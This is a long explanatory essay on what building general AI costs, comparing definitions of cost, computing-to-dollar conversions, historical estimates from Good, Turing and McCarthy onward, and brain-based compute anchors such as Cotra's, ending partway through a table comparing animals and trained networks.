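# What a general AI project costs, and how that compares with large public and private technology budgets

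## What is being priced, and in what money

General AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a computer system that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks, such as writing, planning, calculating and learning a new job. Companies are spending very large sums in the hope of building it, and investors and governments want to know what the finished system will cost. Published estimates differ widely. Part of the difference comes from real uncertainty about the technology, but much of it comes from how analysts define general AI, which expenses they include, and how they convert computing, or the money of another decade, into today's dollars.

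Roman Yampolskiy, who directs a computer security laboratory at the University of Louisville, told an interviewer that the better question now is "how much until AGI?" rather than how long, because anyone who could buy enough computing power could build it today. Windows Central's *AI safety researcher says it's no longer a question of how long* reports that he admitted the sum would be insane, since it would have to buy all the computing power in the world. A guest on the podcast of the venture capital firm a16z predicted that nobody will need a trillion dollars to reach general AI, and that anyone who spends that much on it will have made a very bad investment. Yampolskiy is pricing the machines needed to build it with present methods, bought all at once, while the podcast guest expects an approach that needs far fewer machines.

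### Four meanings of cost

"The cost of general AI" can mean the cost of one final training run, the machines it runs on, or one developer's whole programme, or it can mean an industry's total spending. A training run is the long computation that turns data into a working model, and the final run produces the version a company releases.

Suppose a company buys 100,000 AI chips, with the servers and cabling around them, for $4 billion, and expects them to last four years. Its final training run uses all of them for three months, one sixteenth of their working life, so the run's amortised cost, meaning its share of the purchase price, is $250 million. Over five years the company spends another $6 billion on staff, data, electricity and rented computers for experiments, and many of those experiments fail. Nineteen rivals each spend the same amount and either finish later or never finish.

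| Meaning of "cost" | What it covers | Invented project |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | Three months' use of the machines | $0.25 billion |
| Machines | The purchase of the chips and servers | $4 billion |
| Programme | The machines and $6 billion of other spending | $10 billion |
| Industry | Twenty programmes of the same size | $200 billion |

All four figures are for the same system, and the largest is 800 times the smallest. Adding them together would double-count, because each figure after the first includes the one above it.

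Real figures vary in much the same way. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million in amortised hardware and energy, and that buying the hardware cost $800 million. A whole research programme also costs much more than its final runs. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), final runs took about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024, and between an eighth and a quarter at two smaller Chinese companies. Those shares leave out salaries. Research staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined most closely.

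The final training run can shrink while the programme grows, so final runs alone can be a misleading measure of the total effort. Epoch AI, a research group, explains in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* that OpenAI used less computing for the final run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5. Yet OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

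Company accounts overstate the cost of a general AI project because they include the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending puts the total expenses of the developer Anthropic at about $9.7 billion in 2025, of which $4.1 billion went on training models. The same problem arises on a larger scale with data centres. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in them. Much of that capacity will answer users' requests, so counting all of it would overstate the cost of general AI. The report is also about "general-purpose AI", meaning systems that can do a wide variety of tasks. Such systems already exist, and spending on them does not necessarily go towards building AI that matches people at nearly everything.

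### How the definition changes the price

If general AI already exists, what it cost is already on record. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does exist, in the form of current large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Johnson, summarising the argument for the University of California, writes that general intelligence cannot require knowing everything or avoiding all error, because no person does either. It does not require a body either, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. The four scholars also treat speed, efficiency and profitability as possible results of general intelligence, not as part of its definition.

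Even if general AI has already arrived, its cost depends on the arrival date chosen. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, believes it arrived with the early language models, and made that case with Peter Norvig in 2023, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived" in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that he gave no definition or test. Josh You estimates in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* that between those two dates Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million a year to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, about a ninetyfold increase.

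Under stricter definitions, the price of general AI can only be forecast. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) requires the range and skill of a well-educated adult, measured with the kinds of test that psychologists give to people, on a scale where 100 per cent means general AI. The panel survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a higher standard. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. A system that met the performance standard at ten times the cost of human labour would therefore not qualify. Assuming that a qualifying system comes this century, the median expert on the panel expected agreement by 2050 that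 one exists.

A cost estimate that takes its finishing date from a survey depends on how the survey worded the question. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Others answered the same question about every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116. An occupation is not obviously more than a set of tasks, and Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. They suggested, among other possibilities, that people pictured physical work when they thought of occupations but not when they thought of tasks. A developer that spent $10 billion every year until the forecast date would spend $690 billion more under the "occupations" wording.

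*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticises the definition favoured by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for covering only cognitive tasks and leaving out abilities such as locomotion. If the goal includes physical work such as wiring a house, the project must pay for robots during development and then for another robot to replace each electrician. The paper also objects to a definition from Morris and colleagues, which requires human-level performance or better across a wide range of tasks. It argues that no one could build such a system with finite resources, which would mean that the goal as they state it cannot be priced.

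Whether current systems count as general AI depends on the definition used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that they qualify because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held under only one of several families of definition, the one based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on levels of capability, psychological testing and learning efficiency. Definitions based on economic effect gave no result without evidence on how much labour the systems replace. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, on evidence from 2024 and 2025. Later systems might pass more of the tests, but the disagreement about what to measure would remain. The paper also advises asking who wrote a definition, since a body that profits from a particular verdict is a poor judge of it, even if it happens to be right.

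Some estimates first price a nearer stage, animal-level AI, which is a system with the general learning and behavioural ability of a given animal, such as a mouse. A mouse's brain is much smaller than a person's, so an estimate based on brains gives a lower figure. But it is hard to tell when a machine has matched an animal. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra compared DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft with a honeybee, because it used about as much computing and seemed about as impressive. A passage on the blog Astral Codex Ten contains the objection "Impressive at what?", since winning online games is a very different ability from anything a bee does. One can price the computing needed to match an animal's today, but matching its behaviour is a research goal that may cost much more.

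### Computing and accounting terms

Many estimates start with an amount of computing and convert it into money. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a computer. FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP (a 2 followed by 21 zeros) and GPT-4 with 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many, according to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

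Denain and Wu convert FLOP to dollars like this:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s of one chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price of one chip for one hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. The invented company's chips have a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, close to that of the chip Denain and Wu assume, and run at 30 per cent utilisation. In three months, its 100,000 chips perform about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and use about 220 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $440 million.

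The last two inputs, utilisation and hourly price, are uncertain. Denain and Wu use ranges of 15 to 35 per cent for utilisation during the main part of training and $1.50 to $3 for the hourly price. The same computation costs about $290 million at the highest utilisation and lowest price, and about $1.3 billion at the lowest utilisation and highest price.

The rental figure of $440 million is well above the table's amortised figure of $250 million for the same run, because rental prices have to cover the owner's profit and idle machines. Cottier and colleagues found that rental prices gave costs about twice as high on average for real models, and they regard rental as the less accurate guide for developers that own their hardware. The weakness of amortised cost is that it depends on how fast the hardware is assumed to lose value. The table spread the purchase evenly over four years, while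 Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses about 28 per cent of its value each year as better chips come on sale. By their method, a three-month run costs about $320 million if it starts on the day the $4 billion of machines arrive, and about $230 million if it starts a year later.

Capital expenditure is money spent on assets that last several years, and running cost is the money spent operating them. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre needs $38 billion of capital expenditure and $0.9 billion a year in running costs, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A company pays most of the $38 billion before the centre does any useful work, so its spending in a year of heavy building is far higher than the cost of the computing it did that year.

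Comparisons with past projects, such as Apollo or the Manhattan Project, need two more conversions. Real dollars adjust an old sum for inflation by restating it at the prices of a named later year. If prices have risen tenfold since a project spent $2 billion, it cost $20 billion in real dollars. Share of GDP shows how much of a country's output went to the project. It is one year's spending divided by the value of everything the country produced that year, so $300 billion in a $30 trillion economy is 1 per cent. A common mistake is to divide the total for a long project by the GDP of a single year. If the $300 billion was spent evenly over ten years, the share was 0.1 per cent a year.

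### The first system, the next one and the daily bill

The cost of reaching general AI for the first time is the cost of the whole programme, including its dead ends. Repeating the achievement should cost less, and the drop can be large. OpenAI's final training run for GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, for 32 chips running 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour. In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy trained a model that beat GPT-2's score on a set of standard tests, using eight newer chips for three hours at a total cost of about $73 (quoted in Willison 2026). That is a 600-fold reduction, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Adjusting the 2019 figure for inflation would raise it, so inflation-adjusted dollars are a poor guide to what an old computation would cost today.

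However, the comparison covers only the two runs and omits the research behind them. A follower can skip part of that research, according to Denain and Wu, by drawing on publications and rumours, training on a leading model's output, studying its behaviour, or simply knowing that the thing is possible. But Epoch AI observes in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that a follower must still launch a new run that takes months, and that MiniMax and Zhipu, the two Chinese companies in Denain and Wu's comparison, still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Repeating earlier work is therefore cheaper than inventing it, but not nearly as cheap as Karpathy's $73 suggests. The company that owns a trained model, by contrast, can copy the file for almost nothing.

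The invented company cannot avoid the cost of running each copy. A million copies running day and night at $1 an hour each would cost it about $8.8 billion a year, nearly the price of its whole programme. The running cost for any fixed level of ability also falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of the decline that range from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to a thousandfold a year at some levels of performance. Under a definition with a cost ceiling, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's, that decline can determine when general AI arrives. A system that meets every other condition but costs $500 for work that a person does for $50 fails because it costs ten times as much as the person. If its running cost falls threefold in a year, to about $167, it passes without becoming any more capable.

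## Earlier estimates checked against what happened

People have occasionally estimated the cost of general AI since before the field had a name. Muehlhauser (2016), working for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, tracked down the original texts of many old forecasts and found that the vast majority of early publications gave no view on how fast the field would advance. Most of the forecasts he quotes give at most a date and no cost. The surviving figures come from sources as different as a workshop budget and a remark to a reporter, and several cover only a small part of the work.

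This section compares the earlier estimates with OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 and 2025, which was about $14 billion by Epoch AI's figures. That is a rough measure of what the work has cost, since it covers a single developer and leaves out salaries and earlier years. It counts as the cost of general AI only if current models qualify, as Chen and colleagues argue they do. Sums in today's dollars are adjusted using US consumer prices, which have risen about elevenfold since 1962.

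### A lizard, a baby and Newton

The mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good made the most explicit early estimate. In a 1959 report that Muehlhauser quotes, Good supposed that a machine able to design a better one might cost $100 million. He guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, within a factor of 1.5, which put its arrival between about 1972 and 1989.

Three years later, Good described the stages of building an intelligent machine in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Only about a million of the billions of years of evolution that produced a human baby passed in human form, so Good concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which is handicapped by its small brain. After that, a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would probably be possible "at many times the expense",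 and a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor.

On this argument, most of the research comes before the lizard stage and most of the hardware after it, but Good's figure is for hardware. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and thought it would be "cheap at the price". Muehlhauser transcribes his cost estimate as 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion.

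Good derived the sum from the size of the brain. He wrote that the human cerebral cortex has some 10 billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals. That makes a trillion dendrites, so $500 million allows a twentieth of a cent for each, though Good did not state a price per part. He added that the total might be too high, because future electronic components would work about a million times as fast as a neuron.

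Good's central figure is about $5.5 billion in today's money, so OpenAI's $14 billion is two and a half times as much and well inside his range. His estimate is about as close when measured as a share of GDP. American GDP was roughly $600 billion in 1962, and his central figure, scaled to the same share of GDP today, would be about $25 billion.

The match owes a lot to luck. A Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of 1978, cost about $8 million and had a peak speed of about 1.6 × 10⁸ FLOP/s. Good's $500 million would have bought about sixty of them. At peak speed for four years, they would have performed about 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 17 million times less than OpenAI used to train GPT-4. His figure looks reasonable now because of something he had not predicted: computing became far cheaper in the decades after his deadline. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years.

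The neuron count also left out the work of finding out how a brain functions. In a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, pointed out that even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would know how to connect them to simulate a brain. Good passed on a related warning from R. A. Fairthorne that experiments on artificial networks could be very misleading if the networks had too few components. If so, a team could not work out the price of the baby from experiments on something much smaller than the lizard.

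### Pricing the programmers

In his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, Alan Turing estimated that writing the program would take sixty programmers fifty years. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2018), calculates this as 3,000 programmer-years, which he calls tiny compared with many modern software systems. At $300,000 a year for each programmer, it comes to $900 million.

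Brooks also estimates that AI research had taken at least a million person-years by 2018, more than three hundred times Turing's figure, and he thought general AI was still a long way off. His estimate covers the whole field, including dead ends, while Turing's covers only the work of a team that already knew what to write.

The workshop that gave the field its name had a much smaller budget. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 so that ten people could work together for two months. Six salaries of $1,200 made up more than half the request. The rest would cover two graduate students, travel, rent, a secretary and contingencies, though the listed items add up to only $13,000. IBM and Bell Laboratories would pay their own participants, and the budget did not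 list computer time.

The Rockefeller Foundation offered $7,500 for five weeks of the Dartmouth conference. Robert Morison, one of the foundation's directors, wrote in a letter published by the Rockefeller Archive Center that the new field was hard to grasp clearly and justified "a modest gamble". McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that most participants stayed only briefly, that the group did no real joint work, and that it probably did not spend all the money.

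The Dartmouth group hoped only for a significant advance on one or more problems, such as getting machines to use language, so it would be unfair to count the $13,500 as a failed price for general AI. The group left out machines because, McCarthy and colleagues wrote, the major obstacle was not a lack of machine capacity but people's inability to write programs that took full advantage of it. Marvin Minsky went further in 1961, when he thought it possible, although he doubted it, that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times faster than that machine. Good had priced the hardware and left out the research, while the Dartmouth group made the opposite mistake of treating computing, which has since become the largest expense, as nearly free.

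### Five to 500 years

McCarthy's own laboratory is a fairer test, because it had a goal, a deadline and a record of spending. Muehlhauser quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec as saying that McCarthy founded the Stanford AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Over the ten years from June 1963, the project spent $9.2 million from ARPA, the US defence research agency, including about 43 per cent on personnel and 26 per cent on computing equipment. The money paid for research on computer vision, speech recognition, theorem proving and the control of an artificial arm. Moravec was writing in 1988 and may have exaggerated the original goal, but the laboratory built nothing close to a fully intelligent machine.

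By the end of 1972 McCarthy would no longer name a deadline. In notes arguing for continued defence funding, he wrote that researchers had not yet fully identified the main problems and that the work needed at least one major stroke of genius. He thought no one could give a narrower estimate than five to five hundred years. His vagueness deserves some credit, because people asking for money have a reason to sound confident.

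It also shows that an annual budget is a poor guide to total cost when nobody knows the method or how long the work will take. At the Stanford project's average of $0.92 million a year, five years would cost $4.6 million and five hundred years $460 million. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists also found wide disagreement, with 27 per cent expecting computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 42 per cent thinking it would take more than 50.

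According to a Stanford press release (Blakeslee 1977), McCarthy repeated the range and added that if he had to choose a midpoint he would say 40 years, which gives 2017. In an article from the same year, quoted by Muehlhauser, he said that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. A longer version adds two Maxwells and five Faradays, and Guillén Torres dates it to 1978 in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*.

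The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, so 0.3 of it is $600 million, or about $11 billion today. This estimate was a joke, but no other early figure comes as close to OpenAI's $14 billion. The serious part is that a large engineering budget achieves little until someone has found an idea worth engineering.

Blakeslee was writing about Quasar Industries, which claimed to be past that stage and said it would sell intelligent household robots for $4,000 each within two years. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University went to see one in a Pittsburgh department store and noticed a man in a blue suit who muttered into his hand whenever the robot talked.

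### The programmes of the 1980s

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. A sceptical article in The New York Review of Books objected that leading American researchers had talked a quarter of a century earlier as if the same ambitions were close to fulfilment. Japan spent more than $400 million before the project ended in 1992, and its computer industry showed little interest in the results. The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the defence research agency spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. Its targets included a self-driving vehicle and an automated assistant for fighter pilots.

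Neither total measures the cost of a failed attempt at general AI. Muehlhauser concludes, from mixed evidence, that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that copy a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. Some of these paid for themselves. One that configured orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, but very little of that money went toward general AI.

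Cyc had a broader aim. Douglas Lenat began the project in 1984 at a research consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japan's plans. His team tried to write down, rule by rule, the common-sense knowledge that people never need to state. In 1986 Lenat estimated that this would take about 350 person-years. The project used well over a thousand without producing general AI.

The assumption behind Lenat's estimate matters more than the overrun. He treated common-sense knowledge as a long list of rules and estimated only the cost of entering them. But McCarthy had named common sense as one of the basic unsolved problems in 1977, and in Blakeslee's report he asks what common-sense knowledge there is in the first place.

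### A forum estimate and a pledge

In an online discussion in the early 2010s, Jacob Cannell estimated that solving the technical problems of general AI would cost $1 billion to $100 billion and take 5 to 20 years. Like Good, he reasoned from the brain. He wanted a machine with roughly the memory of a human brain that could use all of it hundreds of times a second. He thought the largest supercomputers built from graphics chips were getting close, although the direct approach might take thousands of chips and expensive connections between them. In his view, designers would not need to understand the whole brain, because they could also draw on general theories of AI.

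Another participant replied that those theories had so far failed to produce anything close to general AI. Cannell answered that people had understood that nuclear weapons and space travel were feasible long before they knew how to achieve either. The participant objected that the first atomic test came only 11 years after Leo Szilard's 1934 patent. Cannell conceded that space travel was the better example, and suggested that a project on the scale of Apollo could produce general AI in about a decade. He put Apollo's cost at $170 billion in 2005 dollars, well above the top of his own range.

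If current models count as general AI, OpenAI's $14 billion and the date both fall within Cannell's estimate. He was also right that developers would use graphics chips. But they built today's models by training large networks on text, with little help from the brain theory he expected to guide them, and they have needed far more than the thousands of chips he predicted.

OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in pledges when they set up the company as a non-profit in December 2015, but it received well under a fifth of that in donations. Even the full amount would have been too small, since it would have paid for about ten weeks of OpenAI's research computing at the 2024 rate.

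By 2017 the founders had begun to work out how much computing general AI might need, and came to believe they would have to raise billions of dollars a year. This estimate was right for 2024 and 2025. The founders had an advantage over everyone before them because they were already training neural networks and could see results improve as they added computing. They also helped make the forecast come true by raising and spending the money.

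### Which estimates came close

| Estimate or budget | Sum at the time | In today's dollars, roughly | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | 3,000 programmer-years | $0.9 billion | Writing the program |
| Dartmouth, 1955 | $13,500 | $170,000 | One summer's research |
| Good, 1962 | $500 million | $5.5 billion | The parts of one machine |
| Stanford, 1963–73 | $9.2 million | $90 million | One laboratory for ten years |
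| McCarthy, 1977 | 0.3 Manhattan Projects | $11 billion | Engineering, once the ideas exist |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–92 | Over $400 million | Over $1 billion | A national computer programme |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | $1 billion | $3 billion | Military AI and computing |
| Cannell, early 2010s | $1–100 billion | $1.5–150 billion | Solving the technical problems |
| OpenAI's pledges, 2015 | $1 billion | $1.4 billion | Starting a laboratory |

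The estimates by Good, McCarthy and Cannell came close to $14 billion, but Good and Cannell each gave a hundredfold range, which made it easy to be close. Good's reasoning was wrong, McCarthy had almost none, and Cannell's was partly right. Only the later view inside OpenAI was based on the cost of a method that was already beginning to work, and the spending it predicted followed within a decade.

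The sums that organisations committed fell short more consistently than the guesses did. A sponsor sets a budget by how much it is willing to risk, as the Rockefeller Foundation did, and the recipients then choose a goal that sounds worth the money. Stanford's $9.2 million in 1963 and OpenAI's $1 billion in 2015 reflected what donors were willing to risk more than how difficult the problem was.

This sample is too small and too odd to support a rule such as multiplying any new estimate by ten. Even for dates, where Muehlhauser had 65 individual forecasts, about 70 per cent came from three groups of people, and he warns against drawing strong conclusions from the pattern. His collection does show how long Good's way of thinking lasted. It contains only three individual forecasts published between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec, and all three were predictions of when computers would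 match the brain's computing power.

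## Estimating from the computing power of brains

The human brain is the one system that everybody agrees has general intelligence, so forecasters since Good have used it as a measuring stick. Later forecasters count the operations a brain performs where Good counted its parts. They assume that a machine would need a comparable amount of computing, and then work out what that amount costs:

cost = FLOP required ÷ FLOP that a dollar buys

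A brain anchor is an estimate of the FLOP required to train a general AI, based on the computing done by a brain or by the evolution of brains. Analysts seldom disagree by more than a factor of ten about how many FLOP a dollar buys, which depends on the price and speed of chips, but their estimates of the FLOP required range from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹. Dividing the FLOP required by the FLOP per dollar gives the cost of only the final training run, not the whole programme.

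### From a retina to a brain

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec 1998) estimates the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ operations per second.

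The multiplication by size is the weak step. By Moravec's own figures, a retina has 100 million neurons and a brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, so scaling by neurons instead of volume would have given an answer a hundred times lower. He supported the higher figure by comparing it with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He put Deep Blue's processing power for chess at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain, and thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. He gave no separate evidence for that fraction, so the comparison adds little support for his estimate.

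The largest supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and were within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's target, but he doubted that anyone would dedicate one to producing a single artificial person. He thought machines with human abilities would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s. The hardware arrived on time, since gaming graphics cards that cost about $1,000 now reach roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at peak.

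For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of making the estimate. One method counts the signals that cross synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each carries 0.1 to 2 signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software.

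That proviso matters a great deal for cost. A $30,000 chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s when it runs at 40 per cent of that peak. Matching Carlsmith's figure therefore takes two or three chips, at a cost of about $75,000, which is less than many people earn in a year. Producing the program that runs on this hardware is the expensive part, and neither Moravec's speed estimate nor Carlsmith's measures how much computing that takes.

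### Cotra's six anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) made six estimates of the computing needed to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Epoch AI explains transformative AI as a model whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A model that only did scientific research might meet this definition without matching people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

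The lifetime anchor is the lowest. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra thought a machine would need more than this to learn. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had already been trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading and was still far less useful than a person. Babies may also start with knowledge from evolution, such as a feel for faces and physical objects. For reasons like these, she raised the figure a thousandfold. She then ruled out amounts so small that some company would already have succeeded with them, which brought her middle estimate to 10²⁸ FLOP.

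Three of the other anchors treat the brain as a guide to the size of the model and take the amount of training from experience with neural networks:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points

Cotra assumed a model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times her figure for the brain, with about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Larger models need more data points, and she used existing networks to estimate how many. Her biggest uncertainty was the number of seconds per data point, which she called the effective horizon length. This is how much experience a developer must observe to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It is about a second for guessing the next word in a text but might be years for learning a profession, because a change that helps the model learn may not show until the learning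 is done. Her short horizons run from one second to 17 minutes, her medium ones up to about a week and a half, and her long ones from nine hours to 32 years.

For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the brain-sized model and the long horizon but cut the parameters to 750 million, the number of bytes in the human genome. Her reason was that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than every possible arrangement of a brain.

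The evolution anchor covers all the computing in the nervous systems of our ancestors and their contemporaries. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP/s, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they would have performed 10²⁵ FLOP every second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the 10¹⁶ seconds since the earliest neurons.

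### What the anchors cost

The same $30,000 chip, running at 40 per cent of its peak for four years (about 126 million seconds), performs 5 × 10²² FLOP, or 1.7 × 10¹⁸ for each dollar of its price. At that rate, the unadjusted human lifetime of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $600,000. Evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOP costs $6 × 10²², which is about 500 million years of world output at the present rate of some $120 trillion a year.

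For a 2026 comparison, Nvidia's Blackwell chips have a peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the same number format. If each chip costs $40,000 and has the same utilization and working life, it provides about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

| Anchor | Cotra's weight | FLOP, with 2020 methods | Cost on the $30,000 chip | Cost on a 2026 chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, unadjusted | none | 10²⁴ | $600,000 | $320,000 |
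| Lifetime, adjusted | 5% | 10²⁸ | $6 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10³¹ | $6 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | $1,800 trillion | $950 trillion |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | $18,000 trillion | $9,500 trillion |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10³⁸ | $6 × 10¹⁹ | $3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | $6 × 10²² | $3 × 10²² |

Cotra kept the last 10 per cent for the possibility that even evolution's total would be too little.

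The newer chip halves every price, a small change when neighbouring rows differ by a factor of ten, a thousand or more. Even that saving disappears once the buyer also pays to build and run the data centre. If each chip draws two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a one-gigawatt data centre holds 500,000 chips. By Epoch AI's figures, such a centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. That comes to about $83,000 per chip over four years, or 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. The simple calculation for the older chip is therefore a fair guide to what a dollar buys in 2026 when all these costs are included.

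Any single price quoted from this table depends on the choice of anchor. Without making an arithmetic error, someone can make general AI look cheap by citing the brain's lifetime computing, or impossible by citing evolution's. Cotra's weights put the middle of her range at the medium horizon, which no government or company could pay for at these prices.

### The price of a bee or a mouse

Animal-level AI looks very cheap if training it takes only as much computing as the animal's brain does in its lifetime. A mouse has about 10¹² synapses, and Cotra used that figure to estimate that its brain runs at roughly 10¹² FLOP/s. At that rate, it performs about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP over a two-year life, which would cost less than $40 on the $30,000 chip. Jacob Cannell, whose early-2010s estimate is discussed above, later put a honeybee's lifetime computing at 10¹⁷ operations, which would cost six cents.

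At these prices, any student could have tried to build an artificial mouse thousands of times. Computing on this scale has not produced one, most likely because evolution, rather than two years of learning, supplied most of a mouse's abilities, including its ability to learn. A developer starting from nothing has to pay to develop those abilities as well.

Cotra made one estimate that includes some of this, the cost of training a model that could pick up an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She guessed that the model would have to be larger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, so she assumed it would run at 10¹¹ FLOP/s and have 3 billion parameters. Her scaling rule calls for about 65 billion data points, each an hour (3,600 seconds) of play, which brings the total to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That much computation would have cost $200 million in 2020 and costs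 about $14 million on the $30,000 chip. She thought nobody had demonstrated such a model because the result would not have been worth the 2020 price.

The same example counted against the genome anchor. Mice and humans have genomes of about the same size, so under that anchor the game-learning model needs only about one data point for each of its 750 million parameters, and Cotra estimated its cost at a little over $2 million. Many laboratories could have afforded that, but researchers had tried to build models that learn in this way and had not succeeded.

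On the evolution anchor, a mouse-level AI would cost as much as a human-level one. Modern mice and humans are both products of the same 600 million years of evolution, and nearly all the computing in Cotra's total took place in animals the size of worms. Whether animal-level AI is a cheap first stage therefore depends on which part of the animal's history the developer has to repeat. The $14 million figure is the most useful of these because it covers developing an ability to learn, not just one animal's experience, but it assumes a single successful run by a team that already knows what to do.

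### Animals and trained networks on one scale

Cannell tried to test the link between computing and ability. He estimated the total computing used to train nine artificial networks and eight biological systems, including the brains of a roundworm, a honeybee, a lizard, a cat, a raven and a human, counting an animal's life as its training. He argued that ranking the systems by this total matches ranking them by ability.

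| System | Operations in training or in a lifetime |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10¹¹ |
| Honeybee | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet, which classifies images | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
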